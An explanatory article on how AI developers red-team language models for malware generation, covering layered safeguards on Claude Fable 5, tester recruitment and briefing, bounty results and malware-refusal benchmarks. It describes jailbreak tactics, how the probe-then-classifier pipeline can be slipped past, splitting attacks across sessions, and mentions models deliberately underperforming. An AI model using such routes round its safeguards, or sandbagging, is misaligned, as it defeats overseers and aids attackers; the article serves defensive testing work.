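# Red-teaming AI models for malware generation with outside security researchers

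## What counts as a malware-generation failure

Large language models, the AI systems behind assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT, can write software, and those that do it well can also write malware. Developers such as Anthropic, which makes Claude, forbid this use and build defences against it. To test these defences, they pay or invite outside security researchers to attack them before criminals do. This is a form of red-teaming, which means testing a system by acting as an adversary would, under agreed rules. The testers may be specialist firms, government institutes or individuals seeking a reward.

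Malware is software made to damage, spy on or take over computers without their owners' consent. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. A wiper destroys data. A stealer collects passwords and other credentials and sends them to the attacker. A worm copies itself from machine to machine, and a backdoor leaves a hidden way back into a system. Real samples often combine these types, and a worm can carry ransomware.

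A malware-generation failure occurs when a model, with its safeguards on, gives substantial help with making malicious software, help that its developer meant to block. Policies on what to block differ between developers and change over time, so nobody can call an output a failure without knowing the developer's policy on the day of the test.

A failure usually comes from a jailbreak, a way of using a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 counts custom harnesses (programs that drive the model automatically) and pipelines of several cooperating models as jailbreaks, along with cleverly worded prompts. A task-specific jailbreak works for one harmful task, while a universal jailbreak works for most or all harmful tasks in a domain. Universal jailbreaks are the greater worry because the attacker does not have to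 start again for each new step. A failure can also occur without a jailbreak, as when a plain request for a stealer produces a working one.

### The layers between a request and an answer

Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, is a good example because the company has described its safeguards in some detail. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, but gave Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards lifted, only to vetted partners who defend important software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the safeguards as "defense in depth", meaning that each layer is imperfect but the layers together are hard to beat.

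The first safeguard is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. As a result, the model refuses many requests for ransomware.

The safety classifiers come next. These are separate systems that screen conversations and block those they rate as harmful. On Fable 5 they work in two stages. A probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Whatever the probe flags goes to a second language model trained specifically for this task, and the two results together determine whether the conversation stops. The split presumably saves money, since the probe reuses numbers that already exist while a second language model has to read the conversation afresh. It also means that an attack the probe misses never reaches the second model.

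To train these classifiers, Anthropic collected examples of forbidden cyber exchanges, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most, and added attacks from its own automated red-teamers. It weighted the data towards long agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps (writing code, running it, correcting it), because it sees those tasks as the route to widespread abuse.

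Anthropic's apps and its main developer API handle blocked requests differently. In the apps, the request falls back to the company's most recent Opus model, which at launch was the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and the app notifies the user. In the API, the default is to block the request and return a category of reason, and fallback is optional. Testers therefore have to track which model responded. If malicious code appears in a chat window after a fallback to Opus 4.8, that model wrote it under its own, looser cyber safeguards, and the failure should be attributed to Opus 4.8.

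Access controls govern who may use which version. A vetted partner who writes an exploit with Mythos 5 is using the model as Anthropic intended. But if an unvetted person had the same access, the access controls would have failed, even if every classifier on Fable 5 worked perfectly.

The last layer is monitoring, which looks for misuse after it has happened. In its launch post, Anthropic said it would keep all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, partly to catch attacks that run across many requests. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes another tool, in use since June 2026, in which Claude writes a short safety assessment of the conversation right after answering. Users do not see the assessment, and it does not block anything. On Fable 5, it caught 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more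 expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Because these figures are measured against another classifier, they do not account for conversations that both systems missed.

In November 2026, Anthropic launched a public beta for business customers that do not allow it to keep their data, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). Automated systems look for patterns across conversations stored in the customer's own cloud storage and send any alerts to the customer's security team. They look across requests because each step of an attack can appear harmless on its own.

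A weakness in one of these layers is a malware-generation failure only if no other layer stops the output. If refusal training fails but the classifier blocks the answer, the tester has found a weakness worth fixing, but not a malware-generation failure. Monitoring acts too late to stop the user from getting the code, but it can lead to the account being closed and limit further misuse.

Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks told SC Media that safeguards like these are "speed bumps rather than barricades", unlikely to stop patient and well-funded attackers. Anthropic similarly thinks that completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible. It aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

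### Which requests the safeguards should stop

Much security work is dual use, meaning it is useful to both attackers and defenders, so a blanket ban would hurt the people who protect systems. In its account of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic sorts cyber use into four classes and gives examples of each.

| Class | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Developing, improving, modifying or debugging malware; defence evasion; delivering malware; moving stolen data out | Block all of it |
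| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits; penetration testing; gaining higher privileges on a system; finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block, until better controls can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems; finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
| Benign | Malware reverse engineering; incident response; ordinary debugging; high-level descriptions of attacks | Allow; a block is probably a mistake |

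An activity belongs in the prohibited class if it offers attackers far more than it offers defenders. Malware development easily meets this criterion. Defence evasion, which means hiding from antivirus software and other detection, is a less clear case, and Anthropic concedes that defenders use it regularly. The company prohibits it anyway because of its potential for harm and because it appears so often in real attacks.

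Exploit writing belongs one class down. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, for instance to gain entry to a system, and professionals write exploits as part of authorised tests. Whether the use is good or bad depends on who is asking and with whose permission. The text of a request rarely proves either, because a penetration tester under contract and an intruder can type the same words. An exploit from Fable 5 is therefore a related kind of safeguard failure, and whether it also counts as help with malware depends on what it was for.

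Whether a request involving malicious code is prohibited depends on the task requested. In reverse engineering, for example, an analyst who gives the model a captured sample and asks what it does is making a benign request, but asking the model to improve the same sample is prohibited. Debugging is also classed as benign, but debugging malware is prohibited.

The topic of a conversation is an even worse guide to whether the model failed. Suppose one person asks how ransomware works, for a staff training session, and learns that it encrypts files, that the attackers hold the key, and that offline backups limit the damage. Another person gets a working program that encrypts files. Only the second conversation is a failure. The first contains a high-level description that Anthropic wants to allow, and blocking it would be over-refusal, the blocking of a legitimate request. Testers who count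 every answer about ransomware as a failure will overstate the number of failures, and they will miss over-refusals if they count every block as a success.

Many cases fall between an explanation and a working sample and are hard to classify. Some tasks in one of Anthropic's internal red-teaming exercises were as simple as encrypting files on a remote server, which backup software does routinely. Whether code for one such step is "substantial help" depends on what else the user already has, and people can reasonably disagree.

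The four classes exclude fraud without malware and tricks that reveal the model's standing instructions. Anthropic leaves such fraud to other safeguards or rules. It publishes the model's standing instructions itself and does not treat tricks that reveal them as a security risk.

What counts as a failure also changes between model releases. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that Fable 5's successor may look for software vulnerabilities, while exploit generation and penetration testing still go to an Opus model. A difficult vulnerability that Fable 5 found in June could have been evidence of a safeguard failure, but the same result from Fable 5.1 is normal behavior.

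### The safety margin and its cost

If a developer sets a classifier to block at a lower level of suspicion, it lets fewer harmful requests through but also blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably benign, and calls this band the "safety margin". A request has to look very clearly safe to pass. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch because it wanted to offer the model's other abilities widely and soon, though it expected the larger margin to frustrate users.

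Accounts differ on how much this disrupted users. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's early figure that at least 95% of Fable 5 sessions ran without any fallback, but that figure covers all sessions, and most people do not use Claude for security work. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics went to Opus 4.8 during his first tests, even though incident response is on Anthropic's own benign list. One tester's early experience is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it suggests that the 95% figure is the wrong one to quote to a security team.

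The over-refusal rate in the Anthropic system card has a similar limit. Fable 5 refused 0.01% of benign prompts through the API and 0.49% in the Claude app. The prompts covered 16 policy areas in seven languages, so at most a small part of them concerned security. The rate also counts only refusals, so it presumably excludes requests that Opus 4.8 answered after a fallback.

The complaints mattered commercially. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic promised users of its coding tool about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session with Fable 5.1. Part of that drop comes from the decision to permit vulnerability finding, so it does not measure how much more accurate the classifiers became.

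The margin also makes failures harder to count. A jailbreak may get past a classifier but reach only material inside the margin, which Anthropic blocked out of caution and which is unlikely to hurt anyone. Anthropic considers this a minor jailbreak, and at the end of June it classified every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 as minor, including the disputed finding that had led to the model's suspension. By the definition above, a minor jailbreak is not a malware-generation failure, because the model gave no substantial help with malware. But Anthropic has an interest in classifying jailbreaks as minor, which is one reason outside testers and severity scores matter.

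### Capability, safeguards and careless code

Three different questions can hide behind the phrase "the model writes dangerous code", and they need different tests.

Accidental security flaws are not malware-generation failures. A programmer might ask for a login page and get one with a flaw that lets strangers in. The result may be dangerous, but nobody asked for anything harmful, so safeguards against misuse should not have blocked the request. The remedy is better code and review. Studies of insecure AI-written code therefore provide almost no evidence about malware-generation failures.

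Testers turn a model's safeguards off to measure its capability, meaning whether it *can* write malware or exploits. ExploitBench, for example, uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser, and measures how far a model gets through 16 steps from a known flaw to a working exploit. Anthropic found that Mythos 5, with safeguards off, averaged 10.44 steps in uninterrupted attempts and reached full control of code execution on more than half of the vulnerabilities. These results show what an attacker could gain from a successful jailbreak, but not how hard the jailbreak would be.

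This section is about whether the model gives such help with its safeguards on. Fable 5's cyber safeguards flagged 407 of 410 ExploitBench episodes, on average after 27 turns. A long task can be well under way before the safeguards flag it, so a tester needs to check what the model had already produced.

Even a perfect score of this kind would leave open the main question, which is how long the safeguards last against someone trying to evade them. Anthropic reported that the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on four other capability tests, but noted that the runs involved no attempts to evade the safeguards. Those results show only what happens when someone asks openly. A criminal who is blocked will rephrase the request, split the job up and try again, and only a test in which someone does the same can answer the main question.

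If a model fails to produce working ransomware in a test, its safeguards may have held, or it may lack the skill. To distinguish the two, Anthropic built a series of offensive tasks, including developing ransomware and worms, that its older models Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete. A newer, stronger model that fails one of these tasks was most likely stopped by a refusal or a block. Anthropic gave some of the tasks to outside firms, asked them to get the model to complete them from start to finish using any jailbreak they could devise, and recorded the effort, expertise and number of attempts required.

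## How developers recruit, equip and brief outside testers

OpenAI has brought in outside experts since 2022, when it tested the image generator DALL·E 2. In August 2022 it began recruiting testers for GPT-4, the language model it released in March 2023. It signed up 41 researchers and professionals, according to *What is Red Teaming?*, a set of case studies from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. OpenAI picked them for their past work in areas of risk. Cybersecurity was one of thirteen such areas, so presumably only a handful of the testers knew much about malware.

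The following year, OpenAI (2023) replaced these one-off engagements with a standing pool, the Red Teaming Network. Applicants needed expertise in a relevant field and no conflicts of interest, but not experience with AI. OpenAI chose members for each project, and they might work as little as five hours a year. This arrangement suits quick specialist opinions better than malware testing, because getting one long agentic task past a modern set of safeguards can take days. OpenAI has since invited safety and security researchers to apply for access to its next models (*Early access for safety testing*), and ITPro reported that the company planned to hire red-teaming organisations as part of its work against malicious cyber use.

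*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail how such a campaign runs. It uses "campaign" to mean a test with a defined scope, covering one model or one issue. The organisers choose the testers and the version of the model they will get, give them an interface and instructions, and turn the findings into repeatable tests. The white paper covers every kind of risk from bias to chemical weapons, so applying it to malware requires adding some detail. It is a developer's account of its own practice, like most of what outsiders know about these campaigns.

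### Choosing the threat and the testers

Red-teaming starts with a threat model, an analysis of who might do what harm, to whom, and by what means. OpenAI's staff write the first draft because they have seen the early test results, and the outside testers then broaden or refine it. For cybersecurity, Ahmad and colleagues suggest asking where the model changes the speed, accuracy, cost or expertise that an attack requires. Their examples are finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, spear phishing (fraudulent messages written for a particular victim) and bug finding. These examples don't include malware, so a tester who relied only on them might never ask the model for ransomware.

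OpenAI's later threat models are more specific. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three disasters that the company's safeguards should prevent: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, the disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and a major intrusion into international finance. It also considers a user who splits the work across sessions, accounts and products so that each step looks permissible. A malware red-teaming campaign that limited testers to one conversation per attempt would not cover this tactic.

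*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) recommends working backwards from the damage. A team testing for malware might start with a hospital that cannot open its files, list the ways an attacker could cause this, and ask where the model would help. The paper also advises checking first what the model can do. If a small model cannot write a working encryption program, elaborate attacks on its safeguards are probably a waste of time.

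The threat model then determines whom to hire. Malware analysts, who take apart captured samples, can judge whether code would work and whether it goes beyond what criminals can already download. Penetration testers know the order of steps in a real attack, so they know which missing piece an attacker would ask for. People skilled at jailbreaking know how to get a model to answer a request it has refused, but they may not be able to tell working information-stealing malware from code that only looks plausible.

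Few people have all of these skills, and organisers have dealt with this in different ways. In 2023, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours over six months with biosecurity experts and taught them how to jailbreak its models, according to the Frontier Model Forum. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, instead combined jailbreakers with cybersecurity experts when it tested Fable 5. Training experts to jailbreak seems slower, but it lets the person who understands the code lead the conversation with the model.

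### Which version of the model to hand over

A tester can reach opposite conclusions from two versions of the same model. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* compares four kinds of access, and the comparison applies to malware roughly as follows.

| Version | What a malware tester can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Early snapshot without safeguards | A first idea of what malicious code the model can write | How well any safeguard works, and often the model's full skill |
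| Pre-release model with some safeguards, such as refusal training | Whether the model itself declines | Whether a classifier would have caught the request anyway |
| Pre-release model with refusals and system safeguards | Whether these layers together stop the code | How monitoring and account bans work on real users |
| Released product | How the whole defence performs | Little, but criminals have access by then too |

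Testing an early snapshot can understate a model's capability. A model that has not finished training is harder to use and less helpful, so a tester may conclude that it cannot write ransomware when the finished version can. Developers avoid this by using a "helpful-only" model, which they train to answer any request, even a harmful one.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that organisations testing GPT-5 for cybersecurity and biological risks had versions with and without safeguards. When a model fails to produce malware, comparing the two versions is another way to tell whether the safeguards held or the model lacks the skill. Several other organisations could read GPT-5's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, which helps testers notice when a model underperforms on purpose.

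Microsoft's experience with GPT-4 supports testing at more than one stage. More than 20 of its in-house experts first explored the raw model in late 2022, with no safeguards from Microsoft. More than 50 then attacked Bing Chat, the product Microsoft built on it, in weekly rounds, and found risks that were not on the list from the raw model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also worked in two stages on ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for its user. According to OpenAI, CAISI used early access to learn how the system was built and later red-teamed the released version.

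Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute and one unnamed partner the launch version of Fable 5's safeguards. Its other outside testers mostly attacked a stand-in, Claude Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards. In the public bounty, the stand-in had the same classifier as Fable 5 but a separately trained probe, because a probe reads the activations of one particular model. An attack that gets past one probe may fail against the other, so results from the stand-in may not hold for Fable 5. One likely advantage of a stand-in is that a successful jailbreak yields only the weaker model's code.

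### The interface and the time allowed

OpenAI has given testers access to its models through the consumer product, the API, and special platforms that display several answers side by side. The consumer product shows a malware tester what an ordinary user would get. The API lets the tester write a program that sends requests, runs the code the model returns and sends any error messages back to the model. A side-by-side platform makes it easy to compare single answers but is probably of little use for a task that takes hundreds of steps.

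Testers often have less freedom than the attackers they imitate. Participants in Anthropic's bounty had no API access and could not rewind a conversation once the safeguards had blocked it. Anthropic cited both restrictions as reasons for caution about the results. Its own automated red-teamer could rewind conversations and continue them for up to 400 turns. Anyone with an ordinary API account can also rewind by sending an edited version of an earlier conversation, so criminals with API access had an option that the outside participants lacked.

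Organisers also have to decide whether to test single answers or agentic tasks. The UK AI Security Institute obtained single answers from Fable 5 on forbidden cyber topics within a few hours, but after about two more days it had managed only parts of long agentic tasks. The same safeguards would therefore have failed quickly in a campaign limited to single answers and held in one limited to complete agentic tasks.

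The time allowed for a test limits the conclusions it can support. Anthropic expects its classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". The firm 10a Labs spent about 20 hours on a ransomware task, which is too short to check that expectation. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, developed an attack on an earlier version of the safeguards, then needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. A team new to the system would presumably have needed longer, which gives developers a reason to keep the same testers across releases.

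Testing before release used to take much longer. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six public exercises, two of which, at OpenAI and Anthropic, ran for six or seven months before release. The UK AI Security Institute described its window for testing Fable 5 as "compressed" and was still testing the model when Anthropic released it.

### What the brief contains

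Ahmad and colleagues write that instructions to testers may include a description of the model and its known limits, its existing safeguards, guidance on the interface, the priority risks, and the format for reporting. The instructions can be open-ended, which helps with unfamiliar risks, or prescribe particular threats and tasks.

Open-ended instructions work less well when time is short. Feffer and colleagues describe crowdworkers who had about 30 to 50 minutes per task and kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Malware testers who chose their own tasks under a short deadline would probably do much the same, producing many simple scripts and no worms. Prescribed tasks avoid this, but then nobody looks for threats the organisers didn't think of. A sensible brief would therefore set some tasks and leave testers some time to explore on their own.

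A malware brief also needs the developer's current list of prohibited uses. SecurityBrief UK reports that the list for Fable 5 covers destructive sabotage and command-and-control infrastructure (the servers attackers use to control infected machines) as well as malware. The brief should define success in a way someone can check, for instance by requiring that the program run and encrypt every file in a test folder, so that code that merely looks like ransomware doesn't count.

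Testers also need to know how much they may contribute themselves. Anthropic's bounty allowed them to add tools, including other models, as long as Claude did all the key intellectual work. Without such a rule, an expert could write the difficult part of a program, have the model fill in the rest and report the result as a serious failure.

The brief should also warn testers that their authorisation will not exempt them from being blocked, since Anthropic expects to block even legitimate red-teaming on Fable 5. Testers under contract should expect to be treated like attackers, which is appropriate when they are testing the safeguards.

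Monitoring can interrupt a test by closing the tester's account halfway through. In 2023, Anthropic's biosecurity experts worked through a secure interface without the monitoring and enforcement that covered the public product. This kept the work going, but nobody tested those two layers. Containing malicious code also means limiting where it may run. In August 2026, OpenAI promised to recommend security controls to outside partners for higher-risk evaluations.

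### From a finding to a repeatable test

OpenAI instructs its testers to record each finding, usually in a set format. A record typically contains the prompt and answer, or the whole conversation, along with the category of harm, a risk level, and notes on how the tester chose that level. Microsoft's team breaks each finding down into the system under test, the actor the tester imitated, the tactics and procedure, the weakness that let the attack through, and the impact. Where possible, it matches the tactics to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods, so that other security teams can compare them with attacks they know.

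Combining the two formats, and adding the effort that Anthropic asks about, gives a record like this one for an invented ransomware finding.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Model, safeguard version, date and interface; which model wrote the answer |
| Actor | A criminal with basic programming skills |
| Procedure | Full conversation and tool log, under restricted access |
| Weakness | The classifier passed a request in a prohibited category |
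| Impact | A program that encrypted every file in a test folder |
| Risk level | High, because the actor could not have written it alone |
| Effort | 14 hours to develop; 3 successes in 20 repeats |

The record should include the number of repeats because language models do not answer the same way every time. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft point out that an ordinary software vulnerability is usually reproducible, while a prompt that worked once on a model may rarely work again. They also warn against having another language model decide the risk level. Automated judges handle simple questions well, such as whether a text contains hate speech, but they are less reliable in specialised fields, which the team says include cybersecurity.

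After the campaign, the developer decides whether its policies cover each example and whether the output violated them. If no policy applies, the developer has to write one or change the behaviour it wants from the model. The developer can then use the examples to build an automated test. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI took testers' prompts, had GPT-4 generate many similar ones, and used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether the system refused or rewrote those that broke the rules.

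The same method should work for single requests for malicious code. An agentic task is harder to turn into a repeatable test because the test must also reproduce the tools, files and machine the model used. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledged that records would need more detail as models began to call other systems. OpenAI used repeatable tests to check GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, but a model that resists all of them may still be vulnerable to a new one.

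### Lessons from Microsoft's red team

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had completed more than 80 operations on over 100 products. Its members are employees, so their experience offers no guidance on recruiting outsiders, but outside testers do the same kind of work. Some of the team's eight lessons concern harms such as bias or distress, which have little to do with malware, while others apply directly.

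The team found that simple attacks often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, or better, and that real attackers prefer them, so it recommends trying them first. This advice may be out of date, at least for the best-defended models. In early 2025, Bullwinkel and colleagues judged that jailbreaking most models took little effort. In 2026, 10a Labs spent its 20 hours on established techniques and could not get ransomware from Fable 5 with its safeguards in place. Simple attacks are still worth an afternoon, if only because a success would be so serious, but a campaign limited to them would now prove little.

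Another lesson is to attack the whole product as well as the model. In one operation, the team broke into a video-processing application through an outdated component unrelated to AI. A malware tester who attacks only the model could miss a connected tool that runs code without any check.

Microsoft's testers rely heavily on automation, and the company has publicly released its tool, PyRIT. It generates variations of a prompt, runs multi-step attacks and scores the answers, so the team can test more cases and estimate how often a failure occurs. People still choose the targets, design attacks on whole systems and recognise harms that no benchmark covers yet. The team distinguishes red-teaming from benchmarking mainly because benchmarks can only measure harms that somebody has already defined.

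The final lesson is that the work never ends, because Bullwinkel and colleagues, like Anthropic, do not expect anyone to build a model that nobody can jailbreak. They want repeated rounds of attack and repair to make an attack cost more than the attacker stands to gain. That standard is hard to meet for ransomware, because a single ransom can pay for a great deal of effort.

### Limits that OpenAI acknowledges

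Ahmad and colleagues list six limits of outside red-teaming. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), a summary for a wider audience published the same day as their paper, includes only three: results go out of date, the work produces dangerous information, and judging the answers takes ever more expertise. It leaves out the cost, the possible harm to testers and the private advantage of early access.

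Results on malware can go out of date within a few months. When Anthropic permitted vulnerability finding on Fable 5.1 in September, it also widened the safety margin around other cyber requests, so some jailbreaks that worked in June may have stopped working. Each record needs rechecking against the new policy and classifier.

The testers' own reports are also dangerous. A written record of a universal jailbreak would be useful to criminals, so organisers have to restrict who can read it, even though sharing it more widely would help other developers fix the same weakness.

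The need for expert testers is also growing faster than the supply. When the security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra, the model found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. Few people can tell quickly whether an exploit for such a flaw is real, and developers need them more as models become more dangerous.

OpenAI asked members of its network to have no conflicts of interest, which is especially hard to arrange for malware because many of the best analysts work for companies that sell protection against it. Early access could let such a company learn what a new model can do months ahead and adjust its products before its competitors. Excluding these companies would rule out many of the most skilled analysts, so having them disclose their interests seems more workable.

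Testing a model for malware generation is probably less psychologically harmful than tests involving violence or child abuse, where testers read disturbing material for hours. OpenAI recommends mental health support, fair pay and informed consent, and Microsoft lets its testers step away from a task.

Ahmad and colleagues concede that the cost may prevent less wealthy organisations from doing this work at scale. They see repeatable tests as a way to get more out of each campaign.

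### Pay, confidentiality and the right to publish

OpenAI's 2025 account of external testing includes excerpts from its contracts with what the company calls third-party assessors, who run independent evaluations, review its methods or give expert judgments. OpenAI treats red-teaming as a separate activity, so its red-teamers may work under somewhat different terms.

It offers every assessor payment, credits for using its models, or both. Some decline the money on principle. No payment depends on the results, which removes one incentive to please the client, but a firm that hopes for another contract still has a reason to do so. Bounties instead pay for success, which becomes a problem when success is very rare. The private bounty on Fable 5 received 2,000 submissions but no successful jailbreaks, and Anthropic decided to continue it as hourly-paid work to keep the participants interested.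 Neither company's account includes its pay rates.

Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements. Under one contract excerpt, they may publish for research or education if the use is non-commercial, reveals nothing confidential and has OpenAI's prior written approval. Confidential information includes the output of unreleased models, the assessor's own work product and the terms of the contract, which may partly explain why pay rates rarely become public. Under another excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years except for trade secrets, and non-commercial researchers may publish results from the generally available version without approval. The Red Teaming Network's 2023 terms were vaguer, and projects under them might stay confidential indefinitely.

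Testers on the stricter terms need OpenAI's permission to tell the public about a malware-generation failure they find before release. Some control is justified because a careless report could give criminals a working jailbreak. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and accuracy, and several organisations have published reports after such a review. Irregular itself left technical details out of *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* because some of the flaws might still exist in systems in use. But outsiders see only the reports that passed, so they cannot tell how many others OpenAI rejected or testers toned down to get approval.

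### Whether public accounts support claims of safety

Feffer and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers' public descriptions of red-teaming were too vague to support claims of safety. They thought presenting red-teaming as an answer to every risk came close to "security theater", measures that reassure people without protecting them. Only three of the six exercises they reviewed led to published examples of harmful output, and none of the developers disclosed the full cost. Testers found problems in every exercise, but no developer withheld its model as a result, and Feffer and colleagues often could not tell whether the developer had fixed the problems.

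They acknowledged that red-teaming had in every case exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, and that companies might be doing effective work in private. But they complained that outsiders had no way to know, and they listed questions that a good public account should answer.

Anthropic's June 2026 account of testing Fable 5 answers many of them. It names most of the testers and gives the types of task, the model version each group attacked and, for several groups, the time spent. It includes both successful and failed attacks, and it lists the restrictions that weaken the results. The criticism that descriptions are vague therefore no longer fits the best current practice.

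Anthropic also did not disclose how many people took part, what they cost, or which of the reported jailbreaks it had closed before launch. It set no clear criterion for success either. The classifiers were expected to hold for several days, but the UK AI Security Institute obtained individual forbidden answers within hours. The classifiers failed if "hold" refers to individual answers, but had not failed by the time of release if it refers to complete attacks. This case shows why Feffer and colleagues wanted organisers to settle such points before the test begins.

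OpenAI publishes a summary of its report on GPT-6 Astra's safeguards but keeps the fuller version internal because, it says, some details could help attackers. That is a fair reason to withhold a jailbreak, but it does not apply to the size or cost of a testing team. Feffer and colleagues noted that publishing cost figures carries little risk and would help others plan their own tests. Without those figures, a university or small government institute cannot tell whether it could afford to repeat a malware-testing campaign.

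## Fixed prompt sets and automated attackers

Repeating a human red-teaming campaign for each new model is slow and expensive, so developers and academics have built malware tests that a computer can rerun whenever a model or its safeguards change. The simplest is a fixed prompt set, a list of requests for malicious code that every model receives in the same wording. An automated attacker, a program usually driven by its own language model, is more flexible because it can respond to the target's refusal with a different prompt.

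Readers usually see the percentages from such tests without the methods behind them. A refusal rate of 29% depends on the model, the prompts the researchers chose, and what their scoring program counted as a refusal.

### How researchers build a prompt set

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) built *RMCBench*, which they describe as the first benchmark of whether models resist requests for malicious code. They searched GitHub for malware and kept 392 projects that at least 200 users had starred. GPT-3.5 summarised what the code did, two authors checked and cleaned up the summaries, and the team turned them into 182 written requests, 80 with openly malicious terms and 102 without. The team made another 100 by adding jailbreaks then circulating publicly.

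Those 282 prompts are the "text-to-code" part of the set. The other 191 are "code-to-code" prompts. Each contains a piece of real malware, and the model's task is to fill in a gap in the code (100 prompts) or translate the program into another programming language (91 prompts).

The gap-filling prompts are a weak test of danger. For most of them, the researchers cut a passage averaging 3.8 lines out of a working program. A model that complied was giving a few lines of malware to someone who already had the rest. Such an answer would probably break Anthropic's current rules, which prohibit modifying or debugging malware, but four lines are rarely the "substantial help" that counts as a malware-generation failure.

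*RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested code agents, which are language models that can run and correct the code they write. The malware part of the benchmark, RedCode-Gen, has 160 prompts, 20 for each of eight categories. These include ransomware, adware and rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence on a machine. GPT-4 drafted the prompts from real malware and written attack scenarios, and the researchers checked each batch by hand before generating the next. Each prompt specifies a function to write and describes in detail what it should do.

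Once a fixed set is built, nobody has to invent new attacks, which is also its main weakness. RMCBench's jailbreaks, most of them written for GPT-3.5, show how quickly a set can become outdated. Adding them to a request cut GPT-3.5's refusal rate from 22.55% to 4% but raised GPT-4's from 35.29% to 56%, presumably because OpenAI had trained the newer model to recognise them. A developer who saw only the GPT-4 result might conclude that the model resisted jailbreaks in general, although the test covered only old ones.

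### How the mix of prompts changes the headline

The figure people quote from RMCBench is that 11 models refused only 28.71% of the prompts on average. They refused 40.36% of the text-to-code prompts and 11.52% of the code-to-code prompts. The overall figure is a mean of the two, weighted by the number of prompts of each kind. Text-to-code makes up 282 of the 473 prompts, or 59.6%, and code-to-code the remaining 40.4%:

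0.596 × 40.36% + 0.404 × 11.52% ≈ 28.7%

A different mix would have changed the headline result even if the models had behaved the same way. The table applies other mixes to the average and to two of the models, GPT-4 and MPT-7B (a small open model from MosaicML).

| Share of text-to-code prompts | Average of 11 models | GPT-4 | MPT-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40.4% | 53.9% | 44.3% |
| 80% | 34.6% | 44.9% | 42.2% |
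| 59.6% (the actual set) | 28.7% | 35.7% | 40.0% |
| 50% | 25.9% | 31.4% | 38.9% |
| 20% | 17.3% | 17.9% | 35.7% |

Even the ranking of models depends on the mix of prompts. MPT-7B refuses more often than GPT-4 on the actual set, but GPT-4 would refuse more often if text-to-code prompts made up more than about 72% of it. The set's proportions don't reflect how criminals use models. For example, it has 91 translation prompts because 91 of the collected malware samples were usable.

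Refusal rates from different benchmarks are hard to compare. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews thirteen public prompt sets released between 2023 and 2025, including RMCBench and RedCode. The sets range from 100 to 12,662 prompts and sort malware into incompatible categories. Young and Moody declined to combine the refusal rates because the result would have been impossible to interpret.

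They also found that none of the thirteen reported a standard statistic for how well several labellers agreed on what counted as a refusal. When they merged the categories into a single list of 22, some were thinly covered, including attacks on firmware (the software built into hardware) and on the supply chain, where an attacker tampers with software that others install. A model could therefore refuse nearly everything in these sets and still help with a firmware or supply-chain attack.

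Anyone could download any of the thirteen sets. This makes results easy to check, but a developer can also train a model on the exact prompts, either deliberately or because a web scrape included them. The model might then refuse those prompts and comply with slightly different ones. Keeping the prompts private avoids this problem, but outsiders then have to trust whoever holds them.

### Separating requests for code from requests for knowledge

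Many prompt sets mix requests to write malware with requests to explain it. A single refusal rate over both cannot show whether a model distinguishes between them. In a set with equal numbers of each, a model that refused all the requests for code and none of the requests for explanation would get the same score as a model that refused all the requests for explanation and none of the requests for code.

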